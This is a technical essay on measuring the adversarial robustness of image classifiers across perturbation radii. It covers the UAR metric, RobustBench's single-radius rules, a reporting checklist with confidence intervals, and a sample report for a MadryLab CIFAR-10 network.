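$$\mathrm{UAR}=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\rho(\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(\varepsilon_k)}$$

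$\mathrm{ATA}(\varepsilon_k)$ is the best accuracy under an attack of size $\varepsilon_k$ among networks of a fixed architecture trained against the same attack, possibly at a different size. The smallest size barely lowers the accuracy of an adversarially trained network, and the largest either cuts it below 25% or confuses people. For ℓ∞ attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, in units of 1/255.

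Dividing by an achievable accuracy is sensible because it doesn't penalize a model for losses that nobody has managed to avoid. But the score is still a sum, and because the sizes double each time, four of the six are at or below 8/255, which gives an advantage to models that are strong at small radii. Over these six sizes, Model C's accuracies add up to 390 and Model D's to 330. C would score 18% higher than D, even though their areas are equal and C has no accuracy left at 16/255.

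Kang and colleagues' main purpose was to test attacks that a network had not seen in training. They averaged the score over six of these: an ℓ1 attack, an elastic warping of the image, changes to its JPEG encoding, and simulated fog, snow and striped noise. For networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the two scores part ways as the training radius grows:

| Training radius (in 1/255) | Clean accuracy | UAR for ℓ∞ | Average UAR for six unseen attacks |
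|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training at 16/255 gives the best ℓ∞ score, but protection against the unseen attacks is best at 4/255 and 8/255. Training at 32/255 protects against them about as well as training at 1/255. Raising the ℓ∞ curve at large radii can therefore lower the curves for other kinds of attack, and no summary of the ℓ∞ curve can show this. Training against ℓ2 attacks gave a better average, up to 50.7.

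Averaging over attacks can hide a weakness that a real attacker would exploit. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) combines three measures into a score from 0 to 100 for models that classify rows of a table, and labels the results in five bands from "Not Robust" to "Very Robust". Its standard version averages performance over all the attacks, so a model could withstand most of them, fail completely against one and still land in a high band.

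## Reporting robustness across radii

Researchers can now estimate a whole robustness curve with about as much computation as one benchmark test, but few publish one. Risse and colleagues surveyed 22 papers, of which 12 gave results at only one radius, five at a handful and five across a wide range. Three of the last five studied randomised smoothing, which produces a certified radius for every image anyway, and a fourth derived a theoretical bound. Only one, by Maini, Wong and Kolter, measured complete curves by attacking networks that don't rely on added noise.

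The survey is small and six years old, but practice seems to have changed little. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues still described benchmarks as testing at a single, arbitrary radius.

### How RobustBench ranks models

The main leaderboard, RobustBench, fixes one radius for each dataset and norm: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. It runs AutoAttack at that radius, and if anyone finds an attack that lowers a model's accuracy further, it also reports the lower figure. The AutoAttack software warns that a result may be unreliable if Square, its gradient-free attack, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

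To enter a model in the ranking, researchers must describe it in a public paper and share its weights. Croce and colleagues also require that the model generally has non-zero gradients, uses no randomness and doesn't run an optimisation to classify an image, because standard attacks are unreliable on models that break these rules. The rules exclude randomised smoothing and analysis by synthesis, two of the approaches designed to make accuracy fall more gradually.

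Croce and colleagues distribute a table with the software that lists 75 robust CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞. A network from Bartoldson's group ranks first, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. MeanSparse ranks second, with 93.60% and 73.10%. The model that leads Bunzel's comparison with 75.28% appears to be MeanSparse, since the clean accuracies match. Bunzel used AutoAttack scores, so the lower 73.10% probably comes from a stronger attack.

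The table scores each model at only one radius, which makes it hard to judge models designed for a range of radii. The network from *MMA Training*, which gives each image its own radius, comes last of the 75 with 41.44%. The table doesn't show whether it is better than the models ranked just above it at other radii or worse everywhere.

### The case for a fixed radius

Testing at a single radius takes little compute and makes results from different papers comparable. RobustBench's organisers can rerun the evaluation of every submission, and each model is tested against the kind of attack its designers trained it to resist.

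Testing at a fixed radius is also a fair way to check a specific claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, only a successful attack with a change smaller than 1.5 refutes the claim. Without a stated limit, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image.

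Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, makes the strongest objection to testing beyond the stated limit. DEEPSEC, a large comparison of attacks and defences, tested CIFAR-10 models at ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.2, roughly three and six times the usual value, and some models at up to 0.6, past the grey-image limit. It also used ℓ0 and ℓ1 attacks to test networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Carlini calls this unfair to the defences and says the radii are too large to be meaningful.

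The objection to the radii is convincing at 0.1 (about 25/255), where perturbations can reliably fool people. It is weaker at 12/255, where there is much less evidence that labels change. It also doesn't rule out measuring the curve of accuracy against radius. Carlini and colleagues consider results from outside a defence's stated limit important and useful, provided nobody presents them as a break of the defence. They recommend plotting accuracy until it reaches zero.

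A result at one radius doesn't establish robustness in general. The precise claim "73.71% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255" doesn't justify calling a model "the most robust CIFAR-10 model", because rankings change with the radius and the norm, and a real attacker has no reason to stop at 8/255. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in deployment. Saving compute is also a weaker reason to report a single radius now that minimum-norm attacks can estimate the whole curve of accuracy against radius with so little computation.

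### What a full report contains

A report that lets readers judge both the stated promise and what happens beyond it needs the following:

1. The norm and the training radius. Each norm needs its own curve. DEEPSEC averaged over norms, and Carlini points out that the result describes an attacker who picks a norm at random, which no real attacker would do.
2. Clean accuracy, because a curve can look gentle just by starting low.
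3. The curve from radius zero until accuracy vanishes. If it never vanishes, the attack is probably failing.
4. Marks on the curve at the training radius and at the estimated label-change radius. Past the second mark, some loss of accuracy is correct.
5. A table of accuracy at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the training radius. The value at 1.5 helps to show whether the loss comes suddenly. For MNIST models trained at 0.3, twice the radius is past the grey-image limit, so 0.35, 0.4 and 0.45 are better choices.
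6. The attack and its settings at every radius, including steps, step size and restarts. An attack that gets less effective at larger radii makes the fall look gentler than it is.
7. The number of test images and a confidence interval.
8. A measure of level, such as average accuracy from zero to twice the training radius, beside measures of shape, such as the retained fraction and the slope ratio.

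Researchers who run a minimum-norm attack can also publish the fooling distance of every image. The file is small, and anyone can use it to redraw the curve, choose other radii or calculate a different summary. Carlini and colleagues recommend also releasing the code and trained model so that others can try stronger attacks. They warn that completely ineffective defences could satisfy every item on their evaluation checklist.

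### Confidence intervals

Robust accuracy is a share of a sample of images, so it has a margin of error. If the share is $p$ and the sample has $n$ images, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 50% on 1,000 images, the standard error is 0.0158 and the 95% margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be 47% or 53%. The margin is almost 10 points with 100 images and 1 point with CIFAR-10's full test set of 10,000. Scionis and colleagues use 1,000 images per model, and RobustBench uses 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

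These margins apply to one radius at a time. The robustness curve is one minus a cumulative distribution, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band that contains the whole curve with 95% probability. For $n$ images, the band's half-width is $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$, which is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 images and 1.4 for 10,000.

When two models are tested on the same images, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose model A scores 52% and model B 50% on 1,000 images. If A alone is right on 40 images and B alone on 20, the difference is 2 points with a margin of 1.5, so A is probably better. If the counts are instead 160 and 140, the difference is still 2 points but the margin is 3.4, and B could easily be the better model. Reports should therefore give an interval for the difference as well as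 for each model's accuracy.

None of these intervals covers errors in the attack. A weak attack makes the measured accuracy too high, however many images it runs on. Attacks with random starting points can also give different results from run to run. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of a one-step attack 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

### A sample report

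MadryLab's CIFAR-10 network, trained at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, is a good test of the checklist because its published results include several larger radii. MadryLab doesn't give the number of test images, so the margins below assume the full 10,000.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-50, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 |
| Norm and training radius | ℓ2, 0.5 |
| Clean accuracy | 90.8% ± 0.6 |
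| Accuracy at 0.25 (half the training radius) | 82.3% ± 0.7 |
| Accuracy at 0.5 (the training radius) | 70.1% ± 0.9 |
| Accuracy at 0.75 (1.5 times) | Not provided |
| Accuracy at 1.0 (twice) | 40.2% ± 1.0 |
| Accuracy at 2.0 (four times) | 5.0% ± 0.4 |
| Radius at which accuracy vanishes | Not provided |
| Label-change radius | Not provided; at most 1.8 for the closest pair of images |
| Attack | PGD, 100 steps of 2.5% of the test radius; restarts not provided |
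| Number of test images | Not provided |
| Level: average accuracy from 0 to 1.0 | About 68%, joining the points with straight lines |
| Shape | Retained fraction 57%, slope ratio 1.4 |
| Full curve and distance for each image | Not provided |

The smallest ℓ2 distance that Risse and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 images of different classes is 3.61, and the limit of 1.8 is half of that. This limit comes from a single pair of images, and people might see a different object in other images after much smaller changes.

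The most important missing value is the accuracy at radius 0.75. Accuracy can't rise with the radius, so it lies between 40.2% and 70.1%. A value near 55% would mean an even decline, while one near 41% would mean that nearly all the loss occurs in the first half of the interval. Scionis and colleagues plot a full curve for this network but don't list its values at these radii.

The choice of attack and sample also affects this network's results. At radius 0.5, its accuracy is 69.24% under AutoAttack, according to the table from Croce and colleagues, and 70.1% under PGD. Using the AutoAttack figure at 0.5 and the PGD figure at 1.0 would lower the slope ratio from 1.44 to 1.34. That change is larger than the ratio's sampling margin of about 0.08, so a report should use the same attack at every radius. On the 1,000 images that Scionis and colleagues used, AutoAttack gave 70.3%. The difference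 from 69.24% is well within the 2.8-point margin for a sample of that size.

### Rejecting a candidate early

A researcher who wants to know whether a new model improves on an established one can stop testing early if the new model's curve after a low-compute test is already below the established model's curve after a full test, because further attacks can only lower the new model's curve.

Scionis and colleagues give an example in ℓ∞. The established model is a CIFAR-10 network from Gowal's group, tested with 12,000 queries per image, and the candidate is the network that Maini's group trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. After 4,000 queries per image, the candidate is less accurate than the established model at every radius. At 8/255, its accuracy is 36.0%, compared with 66.7% for the established model. Stopping the candidate's test there saves 8,000 queries per image, or 8 million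 over the 1,000 test images.

A test of 4,000 queries can only reject a candidate. One that is ahead at that point may fall behind after 12,000 queries, so it still needs the full test. The comparison also requires the same images and norm for both models. If the candidate is behind only at radii above 8/255, the researcher can reject it for perturbations of that size but not for smaller ones.

Rejecting a candidate also depends on how well the established model was tested. That model's curve is an upper bound too, and if masked gradients have inflated it, a better candidate could be wrongly rejected. Running a gradient-free attack on the established model first would guard against this.

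A researcher can reject a model early for low accuracy at a given radius, but not for a low retained fraction, because a stronger attack can raise that fraction. Suppose a fast attack leaves a model with 70% accuracy at the training radius and 20% at twice that radius, a retained fraction of 29%. A stronger attack might lower the first figure to 40% and leave the second at 20%, which raises the fraction to 50%. The researcher therefore has to finish the attacks before judging the shape of the model's accuracy curve.

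### When to call degradation graceful

"Graceful" is a reasonable description of the degradation if accuracy falls at about the same pace past the training radius as before it, and measurements at closely spaced radii show no sudden drop. The network must also have enough accuracy left at the training radius for a collapse to be visible, and the attack must be about equally strong at every radius. The claim should name the norm and the largest radius tested, which should be below the size at which perturbations change the true labels of many inputs.

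The sample network meets some of these conditions. Its slope ratio of 1.4 is well below the highest possible value of 3.4, so a collapse was possible but didn't happen. But without a measurement at 0.75, the evidence can't rule out a sudden drop just past the training radius. The sample report therefore supports only the claim that there is no sign of a collapse by twice the training radius.

Showing that one method degrades more gradually than another requires comparing networks trained at the same radius. As the attack radius grows from 0.5 to 1.0, MadryLab's network trained at 0.5 loses 30 points of robust accuracy, and its network trained at 1.0 loses 16. Both went through ordinary adversarial training, so the smaller loss comes from the larger training radius, which also lowers clean accuracy by 9 points. A researcher who compared methods trained at different radii could present this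 effect as an improvement in the method.

Matching the training radius isn't always enough, because a method can lower clean accuracy in other ways. Suppose a new method trained at 0.5 reaches 82% on clean images and 50% at a radius of 1.0, where it beats MadryLab's network trained at 0.5 by 10 points. MadryLab's network trained at 1.0 has nearly the same clean accuracy as the new method, 81.6%, and scores 52.6% at a radius of 1.0, so raising the training radius would have worked better than using the new method.

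A convincing comparison includes networks trained with ordinary adversarial training at several radii, one matching the new method's training radius and another matching its clean accuracy. At 16/255, for instance, the oracle-aligned method from Addepalli's group beat an AWP network with nearly the same clean accuracy.
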